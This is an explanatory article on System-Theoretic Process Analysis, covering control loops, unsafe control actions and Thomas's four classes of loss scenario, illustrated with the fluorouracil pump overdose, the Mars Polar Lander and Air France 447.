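# Why operators and automated systems take unsafe control actions: incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and mistaken mental models

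## Control loops, unsafe commands and loss scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, preferably while they can still change the design. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines in the system can give, works out when each would be dangerous, and then asks why a person or a piece of software would give it at that point. Each explanation is called a loss scenario. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA with students and colleagues. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that its users work mostly in aviation, defence and car-making; the chemical industry has adopted it less.

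The method treats safety as a matter of control. Someone or something has to keep aircraft apart, hold a reactor below a certain pressure, or keep a drug dose tolerable. An accident means that control was inadequate, whether or not anything broke.

### The control loop

On the afternoon of 31 July 2006, a nurse at a Canadian cancer centre set up a portable infusion pump for a 43-year-old outpatient. The order was for 5,250 mg of the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, given intravenously over four days. The nurse calculated a rate, typed it into the pump, asked a colleague to check it and started the infusion. These details come from *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007), an inquiry by ISMP Canada, a non-profit institute for medication safety.

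This scene has all the parts of a control loop. The nurse is the controller, and the rate and the start command are control actions. The controlled process is the infusion, the drug passing from the bag into the patient. Feedback is whatever the nurse can learn about how the infusion is going, for instance from the pump's screen or from the patient. The controller acts, the process changes, and the controller uses the feedback to decide what to do next.

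Inside every controller there are two further things. One is a set of beliefs about the process. For software, engineers call this the process model, and it may amount to a few stored variables; for a person they call it the mental model. The other is a way of choosing actions given those beliefs, known as the control algorithm in a machine and as procedures or decision-making in a person. The nurse's procedure that afternoon was a piece of arithmetic:

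rate in mL/h = total dose in mg ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ concentration in mg/mL

The nurse left out the division by 24 and arrived at 28.8 mL/h instead of 1.2 mL/h. The error began in how the nurse chose the rate, but the nurse then missed it because of what they believed about infusion rates. The nurse was new to the unit and had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion, and 28.8 mL/h was an ordinary rate for other drugs there. The feedback was also incomplete. The pump's review screen repeated the figures the nurse had entered without calculating a duration, so it never showed that the bag would run dry in about four hours. That evening the patient heard the pump beeping and found the bag empty. The doctors had no antidote to give her at that time, and she died on 22 August.

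In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, the 2004 paper behind the method, Leveson borrows four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the process, have a model of it, and be able to find out what state it is in. The nurse met the first two. The model has to cover the current state of the process, how its variables should relate to each other, and how it can move from one state to another. A thermostat's model needs only one or two variables, while a model for air traffic control needs many.

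A person who controls a process through a machine needs a mental model of the machine as well as one of the process. An infusion pump, for example, is also a controller, and it uses stored values for rate and volume to control the flow of a drug. Whoever programs it must therefore understand both the treatment and the pump.

### The four steps

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the handbook that practitioners work from, divide an analysis into four steps.

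The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. A loss is harm to something that stakeholders value, such as a death, an injury, a destroyed aircraft, a failed mission or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that, in worst-case environmental conditions, leads to a loss. The handbook's nuclear example shows why the method needs both terms. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city lies. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) gives the example of a hospital pump that patients use to dose themselves with painkillers. The losses include death or serious injury and unrelieved pain; the matching hazards are an opioid overdose and an opioid under-dose. Neither hazard mentions a part of the pump. "Pump failure" would be a possible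 cause of a hazard, and listing it at this stage would steer the analyst away from all the other causes.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of all the loops and how they stack. Controllers with more authority sit higher, commands run down and feedback runs up. For the infusion, the prescribing doctor would be at the top, followed by the nurse, the pump and the flow of the drug. An arrow means only that a channel exists, not that commands are obeyed or that feedback arrives or is accurate. Even so, the analyst can sometimes find a flaw from the diagram alone, such as a controller that has to make a decision without any feedback.

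The third step looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case environment. This can happen in four ways. The middle column of the table illustrates them with the handbook's running example, an aircraft's automatic brake, and the right-hand column applies them to the nurse.

| Way of being unsafe | Automatic brake | Nurse and infusion pump |
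|---|---|---|
| Not given | Does not brake during the landing roll, although armed | Does not start the infusion when treatment is due |
| Given | Brakes during a normal takeoff | Sets 28.8 mL/h when the order requires 1.2 mL/h |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Brakes too long after touchdown | Starts the infusion a day late |
| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | Stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Stops the infusion before the full dose has run in |

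Leveson and Thomas consider this list complete. The second way includes commands that are too large, too small or in the wrong direction, so it covers the fluorouracil error.

Analysts write each UCA in the same four parts: the source, the type, the control action and the context. An example is "The nurse (source) provides (type) a rate of 28.8 mL/h (control action) when the order requires 1.2 mL/h (context)." A reference to the hazard follows, here an overdose. The UCA must include the context because designers would not include a command that was unsafe in every context, and 28.8 mL/h is a suitable rate for many infusions.

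The context in an unsafe control action (UCA) must also describe the actual conditions, not what the controller believes. "The automatic brake brakes during a normal takeoff" is a proper UCA. "The automatic brake brakes when its software wrongly registers a landing" is not, because it includes one possible cause and so obscures the others.

The analyst also may not remove an unsafe control action from the list because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard can fail. In the fluorouracil case, the clinic had a second nurse check the calculation. That nurse was on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on paper, and confirmed the wrong rate.

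The fourth step produces the loss scenarios. Some explain why a controller would give an unsafe command, and others explain why a safe command would not take effect, as when a brake valve sticks. In one possible scenario for the fluorouracil UCA, the nurse omits one division and gets a number that matches one on the pharmacy label, which shows the volume per 24 hours prominently and the hourly rate only in parentheses. The nurse takes the match as confirmation, and the pump displays no duration that would contradict it. Several parts of this scenario can be changed. The centre removed the 24-hour figure from its labels soon after the death, and ISMP Canada recommended pumps that block an excessive rate.

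### Where the method came from

Leveson came to safety from computer science. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) recalls that in her first week as a professor, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her about a problem with what he called "software safety" on a torpedo project. Some two decades later, around 2000, she had grown discouraged because engineers were carrying out their safety analyses diligently, yet the analyses seemed to have little effect on accidents. She concluded that the analyses rested on faulty assumptions.

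The 2004 paper proposed a replacement accident model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It drew on the systems approach to safety that aerospace engineers had practised since the 1950s, and on the work of Jens Rasmussen in Europe, who had described accidents as the slow drift of whole organisations towards the edge of safe practice. STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen and does not give analysts steps to follow. STPA provides those steps for accidents that have not happened yet, and a sister method, CAST, provides them for accidents that have. The 2011 book gave STPA a chapter, with two numbered steps for finding hazardous control actions and their causes. The 2018 handbook set out the four-step form.

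### Why the analysis does not start from failures

The older methods that Leveson had in mind analyse failures. In a fault tree, the analyst starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects forwards. If there are estimates of how often the parts fail, the analyst can combine them into a probability that the whole system will fail. Leveson and Thomas grant that this approach works well enough for electromechanical equipment. It depends on parts behaving the same way alone as they do together, and on accidents being caused by failures.

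The second assumption did not hold at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. It did this when a signal indicated low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, the catalyst had just gone in and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Leveson points out that no component failed, including the software, and that more reliable components would not have helped. A rule that the water valve must always open before the catalyst valve would have prevented the accident.

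The infusion pump fits the same pattern. An FMEA of the pump would cover dead batteries and jammed mechanisms, but that afternoon the pump delivered the drug at the rate it had been given. Reliability and safety are different properties. *Safety-III*, Leveson's paper on healthcare, illustrates this with a gun that is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall, though firing it is far more dangerous in the mall.

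STPA includes component failures, such as a dead sensor or a stuck valve, among the possible causes it considers, so in principle it covers what older methods cover and more. Whether analysts find more with it in practice is an empirical question.

### "Human error" as a question

A method built on failures tends to treat a person as a component whose specification is the written procedure, so any departure from the procedure counts as a failure. Leveson objects that people almost never follow written procedures to the letter, even in nuclear control rooms, because they have deadlines and workloads that the procedures don't account for. Without striking, workers can put pressure on management just by following every rule exactly. After an accident, investigators can therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a rule, so one would expect to see the familiar figure that operator error causes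 70 to 80 per cent of accidents, whatever the real causes were. Hindsight makes this worse, because the critical piece of information stands out only after people know the outcome.

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, shows how many explanations the same events can support. The pilots wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them typed R into the flight computer because the approach chart gave that as Rozo's identifier. In the computer's database, R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson lists seven explanations of why typing R led to the turn, including that the pilot did not verify the new course, that the chart and the database used different names, that the display did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest, and that there was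 no international standard for such databases. Logically, each is a complete explanation. The Colombian investigators named four causes and attributed them all to the crew. An American jury later assigned 75 per cent of the responsibility to the airline and divided the rest between the two companies that had supplied the computer system and its data.

So when an operator makes an error, analysts using STPA ask why. In 2014, operators restarting a reactor at the Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, kept heating it when it was already too hot, and it exploded. More heat seemed sensible to them because their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, they expected alarms during a restart, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. They also believed, as the plant's designers did, that the two substances inside could not react with each other.

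ISMP Canada asked the same kind of question about the nurse and found 16 causal factors. Its method rests on the assumption that anyone in the same circumstances would have produced the same outcome. That is surely too strong, since a colleague who knew the protocol might well have questioned the rate. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that replacing the person is unlikely to prevent the mistake, because different people in different hospitals keep making much the same one. The institute found seven earlier cases like this one, all fatal. In a bulletin on similar pumps, ISMP Canada (2021) still described mix-ups between units, such as an order in milligrams per hour entered as millilitres per hour.

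Several causes of unsafe control actions concern what the controller knows, and three matter most here. Feedback can omit information the controller needs to choose a safe action. An explanation that comes with an automated system's output can mislead the person who relies on it. A controller's beliefs about the system can also differ from how the system behaves.

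## How an analyst builds a loss scenario

The fourth step of STPA used to be the least orderly. An analyst took an unsafe control action (UCA) and asked why the controller would act that way, using a diagram of the control loop that listed more than a dozen possible flaws, such as delayed feedback and conflicting commands. One engineer complained that "the scenario process feels ad-hoc", and engineers wanted something similar to the fixed four-part wording of UCAs, which they liked.

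John Thomas, the MIT engineer who wrote the 2018 handbook with Leveson, responded with a stricter procedure. He described it in two slide decks, *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) and the fuller *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024), which he presented in March 2025. The handbook already contained the main ideas in looser form, and Thomas added fixed wording and a fixed order of steps. He reports that trials of the procedure have always found causes that earlier analyses overlooked. He concedes that it takes longer to teach, and he does not know whether it takes longer to carry out. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (MIT STAMP Workshop, 2025), a presentation, includes the procedure as its example of the improvements practitioners should keep up with.

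### The Mars Polar Lander

Thomas's worked example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which reached Mars on 3 December 1999. Its signal stopped as planned when it turned to face the atmosphere and its antenna pointed away from Earth, but nobody heard from it again. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, concluded in JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) that the descent engines had probably shut down too early.

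Each of the three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The legs unfolded during the descent, and the movement could briefly trip a sensor. The software stored that signal. When it started to act on touchdown signals at a height of 40 metres, the stored signal caused it to cut the engines. The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. A fall of 40 metres in Martian gravity would increase that to about 22 metres per second, which agrees with the impact speed of 80 km/h that Thomas gives.

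On this account, no component failed. The sensors responded to movement in the legs, and the software followed its instructions. The lander sent no data during the descent, so the board could not rule out other causes but had "little doubt" about this one.

### The four classes

The unsafe control action in Thomas's example is "Thruster Controller provides Disable-Thruster Cmd when lander is in the air." The analyst first writes four broad scenarios for it, one for each part of the control loop where the problem could be.

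An analyst can derive the four types of scenario by working back from the bad outcome, in which the engines are off in mid-air. If the engines received no command to shut down, the process misbehaved by itself. If they received a command that the thruster controller did not send, something went wrong on the path between the controller and the engines. If the controller did send the command, its input was either right or wrong, which gives the last two types.

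The table gives the wording of each class for UCAs in which the controller gives a command and for UCAs in which it fails to give one.

| Class | The controller gives an unsafe command | The controller fails to give a needed command |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behaviour | Controller provides the command in the context; an input correctly indicates the context | Controller does not provide the command in the context; an input correctly indicates the context |
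| 2. Unsafe feedback | Feedback or other input does not adequately indicate the context; the context is true | The same |
| 3. Unsafe control execution | Controller does not provide the command; the process receives it anyway | Controller provides the command; the process does not receive it |
| 4. Unsafe process behaviour | Process does not receive the command; it behaves as if it had | Process receives the command; it does not respond |

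For commands with the wrong timing or duration, the analyst adds the timing to the same sentences. A class 1 scenario might then be that the controller provides the command too late even though its input indicated the context on time. The 2024 slides mostly use "inadequate" to describe the classes, while the later slides use "unsafe".

In classes 3 and 4 the analyst reverses the UCA, assuming that the controller does the right thing and looking for ways the result could be the same as if it had not. These scenarios matter for safety, but they do not explain a bad decision. Classes 1 and 2 do, and together they cover every way a controller comes to issue the unsafe command, because any input that ought to show the context, such as the touchdown signal, either correctly showed that the lander was in the air when the command was sent or did not.

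The argument shows that every cause has a place in the scheme, but the analyst still has to think of each one. It also covers only the UCAs that the analyst found in the third step.

An accident can fall into both classes. A controller with two inputs may have one that is right and one that is wrong, which gives the analyst a scenario in each class. The class can also depend on when the input is judged. When the lander's legs unfolded, the touchdown signal was false, which is class 2. By the time the lander reached 40 metres, the brief signal had presumably passed and the sensors correctly showed no contact, but the software relied on its stored value, which is class 1. These overlaps cause some repetition but leave no scenario outside the classes.

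A newer example has a person as the controller and a missing command as the UCA. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026), a workshop exercise by Thomas and two Google employees, an on-call engineer does not return an online service to its previous version when the current version is harming customers. The four classes produce quite different stories:

- **Class 1:** the engineer sees the error reports but believes that customers are unaffected, because none has complained.
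- **Class 2:** the monitoring system tests the service with artificial requests, and these never touch the part that is broken.
- **Class 3:** the engineer orders the return to the old version, but a freeze on all changes blocks the order.
- **Class 4:** the order arrives, but the old version needs a database version that no longer exists.

The last two classes are not always easy to tell apart. Thomas and colleagues put a missing approval from a second engineer in class 4, though it could equally be called an obstacle on the control path. The choice of class matters little as long as the analyst lists the scenario.

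### Looking inside the controller

In a class 1 scenario, the controller receives correct input but still issues the unsafe command. The analyst has to find out what could cause this. Thomas requires the analyst to consider causes that don't involve any failure as well as those that do.

The quick way to build a loss scenario is to ask people who know the system why a controller would take an unsafe action. On one project this took less than 15 minutes. The experts answered that the controller was designed to fall back on a default in certain conditions, that another input had made the command look reasonable, and that no other action was feasible. Thomas thinks this may be enough for an early concept or a light analysis.

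To be more rigorous, the analyst goes through a general six-part model of a controller and asks how each part could explain the command. The same parts, with some changes, also describe a human controller. The lander examples below are hypothetical.

1. **Responsibilities.** The designers may have made the controller responsible for something that conflicts with safety in this context, such as cutting thrust at the first sign of contact whatever else is happening. Responsibilities can be fixed in the design, assigned during operation, or changed by the controller itself.
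2. **Decision rule.** The rule for choosing actions may lead to the command even when the beliefs are true. For example, the software might shut the engines down after a set time as a fallback.
3. **Beliefs.** The controller may hold something false about the process, here that the lander is on the ground.
4. **Updating of beliefs.** The controller may turn inputs into beliefs badly. It may resolve a conflict between two inputs the wrong way, or assume a value when an input is missing.
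5. **Internal state.** The controller may be in a mode in which it ignores the correct input. A fault earlier in the descent could have put it there.
6. **Other inputs.** Something else may have outweighed the correct input, for instance a false altitude reading or a command from another controller.

Beliefs and their updating are separate items because a false belief on its own gives an engineer little to fix. "The software believes that the lander is on the ground" is true of many possible designs, each with a different flaw, so the analyst also has to explain how the belief came about. Thomas reuses the four ways a command can be unsafe to list how updating can go wrong, and he pairs each with a matching flaw in the feedback. The third column below applies them to the lander.

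| How updating goes wrong | Matching flaw in the feedback | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| The belief never changes, or a wrong default stands until the first input arrives | Feedback is missing, or present when it should not be | The stored value starts as "on the ground" and nothing has yet replaced it |
| The controller changes the belief wrongly | Feedback arrives that suggests the wrong thing | The software takes one brief pulse for a landing |
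| The belief changes too late or too early | Feedback arrives too late or too early | The lander bounces, and the software is slow to register that it is in the air again |
| Updating stops too soon or goes on too long | Feedback stops too soon or goes on too long | The software stops reading the sensors after the first contact signal |

As the feedback column shows, the same false belief can originate inside or outside the controller. If the altitude reading arrives late, the belief will be out of date however well the software handles the reading. If the reading arrives on time but the software takes two seconds to process it, the delay occurs inside the controller.

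Thomas gives a rule for when an analyst should stop asking why. Refinement of a class 1 scenario ends at the controller's boundary, once the analyst has identified which input would produce the UCA. Suppose the software cuts the engines because it never received an altitude reading and so treats the lander as landed. The class 1 analysis ends with the missing reading. The analyst examines why it was missing in a class 2 scenario, in which the altitude feedback does not show the true height. If the input is an unsafe command from another controller, the analyst adds that command to the list of UCAs from the third step and analyses it in the same way.

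### Alternating between scenarios and solutions

Engineers start changing the design before they have a full set of detailed scenarios. Thomas divides the work into four parts: broad scenarios, broad solutions, refined scenarios and refined solutions. The first two need only the control structure, so a team can complete them before anyone has chosen a sensor or written code. The other two can proceed alongside development as details become available. The 2024 slides recommend refining a scenario only if the team has not yet found a solution. This saves effort because if a design change rules out a broad scenario, its many possible causes no longer need separate treatment.

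Solutions can be structural, such as a new source of feedback or an additional controller, or behavioural, such as a rule that the controller must not act under certain conditions. They need not involve the part of the loop where the problem began.

In a Class 1 scenario, the lander's thruster controller sends the disable command even though the touchdown input correctly indicates that the lander is still in the air. Thomas suggests a mechanical device that prevents the engines from cutting out before landing, or a rule that the software must not cut them without an active landing signal. The real software had no such rule. With it, a signal left over from the unfolding of the legs would not by itself have shut off the engines at 40 metres.

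Thomas then adds an invented detail to the scenario. If any fault occurs during the descent, the controller stops using the touchdown input and switches to something else. This detail makes the remedies more specific. Engineers could provide a way to clear the fault, let the controller accept two agreeing sensors out of three instead of ignoring all three, or use the radar altimeter as a backup.

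In a **Class 2** scenario, the lander is in the air, but the touchdown feedback does not show this. At this broad level, the team could add the radar altimeter as a second source of feedback, or have the software ignore touchdown signals shorter than a set number of milliseconds.

To refine the scenario, Thomas assumes the sensor is working properly and reasons backwards from its report. He simplifies the sensor to a device that reports touchdown when vibration exceeds some threshold. If it reported touchdown and had not failed, vibration must have exceeded that threshold. The analyst can therefore ask the engineers what could shake the footpads that hard while the lander is still in the air. Possible answers include the unfolding of the legs and the jolt of the parachute. This question is much easier to answer than "what could go wrong with the touchdown sensor?", which prompts engineers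 to list ways for sensors to break. Possible remedies include ignoring the sensors until late in the descent and detecting touchdown by some means other than vibration.

**Class 3.** The controller does not send the disable command, yet the lander receives it. Thomas gives the wording for this class and the next but no design changes, so the lander details and remedies were added here as illustrations. The general causes he lists include a second controller sending the command and an old command arriving late from a buffer. On the lander, the electronics that operate the engine valves could reject any shutdown command that is out of date or comes from the wrong source. The mechanical device from class 1 would also help, because it acts on the engines regardless of who sent the command. The software rule from class 1 would not help, because this command never passes through the thruster controller's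 logic.

In a **Class 4** scenario, the engines stop without receiving a disable command. They might run out of propellant, or a fuel line might freeze. JPL's board examined inadequate temperature control in the propulsion system and the failure of a propulsion component during the descent. Suitable changes would be a larger propellant reserve, and heaters with a temperature check before the descent begins. Changing the touchdown software would not prevent these failures.

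Thomas argues that the missing software rule looks obvious once the class 1 scenario is written down, but much less obvious to someone reading a thousand pages of design documents. He writes that the safety assessment overlooked the rule's absence because it relied on failure-based methods such as fault trees. However, after NASA lost the lander's sister craft in September 1999, JPL assembled a team of more than 50 senior experts, whose fault tree for the descent did include a premature touchdown signal. The team was satisfied after Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, described how it had designed and tested the software.

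A failure-based method did find this scenario, but only when the lander was already on its way to Mars. The description that reassured the experts did not match what the software did. Young reported in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that nobody had written a requirement for the software to clear spurious signals. The system test might have exposed the fault, but technicians had wired the touchdown sensors wrongly, and nobody repeated the test with the correct wiring. The case supports a narrower claim than Thomas's, that a scenario found by any method helps only if engineers act on it. If they had written this one down early and turned it into a requirement, programmers would have known what to build and testers what to check.

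### Where the three causes belong

An analyst can place incomplete feedback, misleading explanations and mistaken mental models in Thomas's scheme, although he does not sort his scenarios into these three categories. Where each one is placed affects what an engineer should change.

Incomplete feedback belongs in class 2, where the context is true but the feedback that reaches the controller does not adequately show it. For example, the infusion pump never displayed how long the bag would last. Thomas also counts feedback as inadequate when it arrives in a form the controller cannot use, or in such quantity that the controller cannot keep up. A correct reading on the fourth page of a log may therefore count as inadequate feedback, even though it was available.

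A mistaken belief that persists despite correct input belongs in class 1. At the Moerdijk plant, operators expected alarms during a restart. To the extent that those alarms signalled real trouble, the operators had correct input and interpreted it as normal. The missing display of how fast the temperature was rising belongs in class 2. Both contributed to the decision to keep heating, and an analyst who recorded only one would leave the other unaddressed. In the fluorouracil overdose, the nurse's miscalculation from a correct order is likewise class 1, and the missing duration is class 2.

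Misleading explanations are harder to place because an explanation is itself an input that competes with the other information reaching the operator. Imagine software that advises a doctor on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The UCA is that the doctor does not order antibiotics when the patient has sepsis. The software rates the risk as low and lists a normal level of lactate, a blood substance that often rises in sepsis, as the reason. But that result is from yesterday, and today's is high.

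The scenario is class 1 if today's result is on the doctor's screen but the doctor discounts it because of the explanation, since one input has then overridden another that was correct. It is class 2 if the result has not reached the screen and nothing else there points to sepsis, since the explanation is then the only signal the doctor has.

The two cases need different remedies. In the second, the doctor needs the missing result, which training in scepticism would not supply. In the first, the doctor already has the result, so another copy would add little. Printing the date of the test beside the explanation would help more, as would having the software flag the conflict between the two results. Under Thomas's stopping rule, the class 1 analysis ends when the analyst has named the explanation as the input that outweighed the correct one. The analyst needs a separate scenario, with the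 software as the controller, to explain why the software cited an old result.

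## What changes when the controller is a person

Software reads the inputs its programmers specified and handles the same reading in the same way each time. A nurse may watch one monitor and miss the one beside it, or discount an alarming figure because the same alarm was false on the last shift. These behaviors fit under beliefs and their updating in Thomas's six-part controller, but an engineer with no training in psychology may not know what to write there. Leveson supervised three MIT master's theses intended to help with this.

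### Why the action seemed right

Thornberry's *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) added two categories of cause for unsafe human actions to the three that STPA analysts already had. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, in which the person misses the information or misinterprets it. The other is inappropriate affordance of action. In psychology, an affordance is an action that an object or situation seems to offer. For example, a flat plate on a door suggests pushing. A control can therefore suggest the wrong movement even to someone whose beliefs about the process are correct.

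Thornberry applied the larger set to an existing analysis of the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed manoeuvre for airliners that follow the same route, and found further causes and some new unsafe control actions.

Three years later France, in *Engineering for humans*, argued that STPA told analysts to look for the conditions behind an error but gave them little help in understanding why people behave as they do. France's method asks three questions:

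1. How did the operator choose the action?
2. What did the operator believe about the process, the automation and the environment?
3. How did the operator form those beliefs and keep them up to date?

France applied the method to four versions of an automated parking system, each with a different level of automation. Suppose such a car is reversing into a space and the driver does not brake as it nears a low post. The driver believes the car has detected the post and will brake, because it has stopped for walls before. Knowing only that the driver failed to brake doesn't help a designer decide what to change. Knowing how the driver came to that belief does help, since the screen could show which obstacles the sensors have found.

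### Attention, memory and goals

France studied people who operate machines. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the work to the people above them, such as hospital managers and regulators. She kept Thomas's six-part structure but changed three of the parts. The process model becomes a mental model, which develops through training and experience and keeps changing. "Interpretation" becomes information processing, to account for limits on attention and memory. The controller's internal state becomes the person's current goal.

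Attention is limited because noticing a signal, understanding it and predicting what comes next all draw on the same mental resources. Harrington describes a new nurse at a bedside when several alarms go off together. Working out what each one means takes so much effort that little is left for judging how the patient's condition will change. An experienced nurse may recognise the combination at once. Experience helps memory in a similar way. A doctor can hold a familiar cluster of symptoms in mind as one item, while a doctor outside their specialty has to hold each symptom separately.

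Replacing state with goal needs more defence. A vending machine ignores a selection until someone has paid, then responds to the same button by dropping a can. Harrington argues that people have no comparable modes, apart from being conscious or unconscious, and that their goals change how they respond to the same input. In her example, hospital managers want fewer missed laboratory results, so they require clinicians to acknowledge each one within an hour. The clinicians want to avoid a reprimand and get into the habit of clicking "acknowledged" before they have evaluated the result, so the feedback managers receive makes the policy look successful.

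People also act to find things out. A doctor who cannot settle on a diagnosis may give a treatment to see whether it helps, and that treatment can itself be an unsafe control action.

Harrington turned this material into fill-in templates for scenarios. She counts 113: 46 for class 1 (the input was right), 33 for class 2 (the input was inadequate), and 17 each for classes 3 and 4. The table applies shortened versions of three templates to an invented case on a surgical ward, where the unsafe control action is "The doctor does not reverse an opioid painkiller when the patient's breathing is failing."

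| Template, shortened | Filled in for the doctor | A change that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1: the new input "conflicted with their initial hypothesis of the system state" and did not stand out | The doctor has put the patient's drowsiness down to the anaesthetic. The breathing rate has since fallen from 14 to 8 a minute, but the figure sits in a column of others | Show the trend and flag the fall |
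| Class 2: the controller takes the input as a direct sign of the system's state, but it measures "a different construct" | The doctor reads normal blood oxygen as normal breathing. The patient is receiving extra oxygen, which can keep that figure up while carbon dioxide accumulates | Measure exhaled carbon dioxide |
| Class 1: the controller ignores the input, being "focused on improving a different metric" | The hospital tracks pain scores, and the doctor is concentrating on keeping this patient's score low | Track over-sedation as well |

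All three end with the same doctor not giving the same drug, and each remedy would do little for the other two.

The templates are prompts, and experts on the system still have to judge which are plausible. Harrington tried all 113 on one unsafe control action, a US regulator acting too late against the maker of a faulty home test, and developed eleven into full scenarios, in addition to six from an earlier analysis. At 113 prompts per action, a study with 50 unsafe control actions would produce 5,650. Harrington concedes that this number could overwhelm analysts and that the prompts are sometimes repetitive. For instance, the one about an initial hypothesis appears in the same words under two headings.

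### Air France 447

*Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) demonstrates the method on the loss of Air France flight 447. It examines how pilots control pitch, the angle of the aircraft's nose, when recovering from a stall. The evidence comes from the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, which recovered both flight recorders from the seabed and recalculated much of what the pilots' displays had shown.

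According to BEA's *Final Report* (2012), the Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. Shortly after 02:00 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft, while the pilot monitoring him had 4,479.

The aircraft measured its speed with three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked them briefly, and a blocked probe gives a reading that is far too low. When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". This change removed the protection that prevents a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back.

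A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too steep. Lift then drops, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330 did not display this angle to its pilots, but its computers used it to trigger a stall warning, a synthetic voice saying "stall, stall" followed by the sound of a cricket.

| Time (UTC) | What the pilots and the aircraft did | What the pilots could see or hear |
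|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The pilot flying takes over and raises the nose | The speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60. Two brief stall warnings follow |
| 02:10:16 | The pilot monitoring says "we've lost the speeds". The nose rises to 11 degrees | A series of fault messages, none of which names unreliable airspeed |
| 02:10:36 | The aircraft is above its cruising altitude of 35,000 feet and still climbing | The speed on the left display is correct again, at 223 knots |
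| 02:10:47 | The pilot flying reduces thrust | The guidance bars on the displays return for 53 seconds |
| 02:10:51 | The pilot flying sets full thrust and keeps raising the nose | The stall warning starts, and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 02:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute | Within seconds the recorded speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
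| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose | The speeds become valid and the stall warning starts again |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board | Ground proximity warnings in the last seconds |

The loss of speed readings did not in itself upset the aircraft. BEA simulated the first minute without pilot input, and the aircraft gradually rolled to the left while its pitch and altitude changed little.

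### The command and the beliefs behind it

The unsafe control action, in STPA's four-part wording, is "The pilot flying provides nose-up commands when the aircraft is approaching a stall or has stalled." It leads to the hazard that the aircraft leaves controlled flight. The scenario was class 1 during the 54 seconds of continuous warning, because one input correctly indicated the danger. After the warning stopped, it was also class 2, because someone could still work out from the altitude and pitch displays that the aircraft had stalled, but no alert indicated it.

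France's second and third questions are what the pilot believed and where the belief came from. BEA suggests several possible answers, and in most of them the belief came from a particular signal.

The pilot may have pulled the nose up to return to cruising altitude. When the autopilot disconnected, his display may have shown a loss of about 300 feet. Much of that loss was probably false, because a blocked probe on this aircraft also lowers the indicated altitude, by 300 to 350 feet in the two main systems. He had also wanted to climb out of the cloud for some time, so he already had a reason to climb.

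**The stall warning was unreliable.** The two early warnings were correct, since the pilot's own pull on the stick had raised the angle of attack, but each lasted less than a second and was easy to take for a fault. BEA calculated that the alarm should have continued for several seconds. The angle that triggers the warning depends on speed, and the falsely low speed readings raised it to about 10 degrees, which probably cut the warnings off.

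The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. BEA describes this as a common belief, but it is true only in normal law. The pilot monitoring had read out the change to alternate law, but the pilot flying may not have taken in what the change meant.

**The pilot may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast.** The air was noisy and the aircraft was shaking. The shaking was probably buffet, the vibration of a wing close to a stall, which pilots wrongly associate with excessive speed. A message on the central display gave a maximum speed but no minimum. An arrow on the speed scale indicated acceleration because the measured speed had just jumped as a probe cleared, and the computers calculate the arrow from recent changes in measured speed. Raising the nose is a sensible way to slow down if a pilot thinks he is flying too fast.

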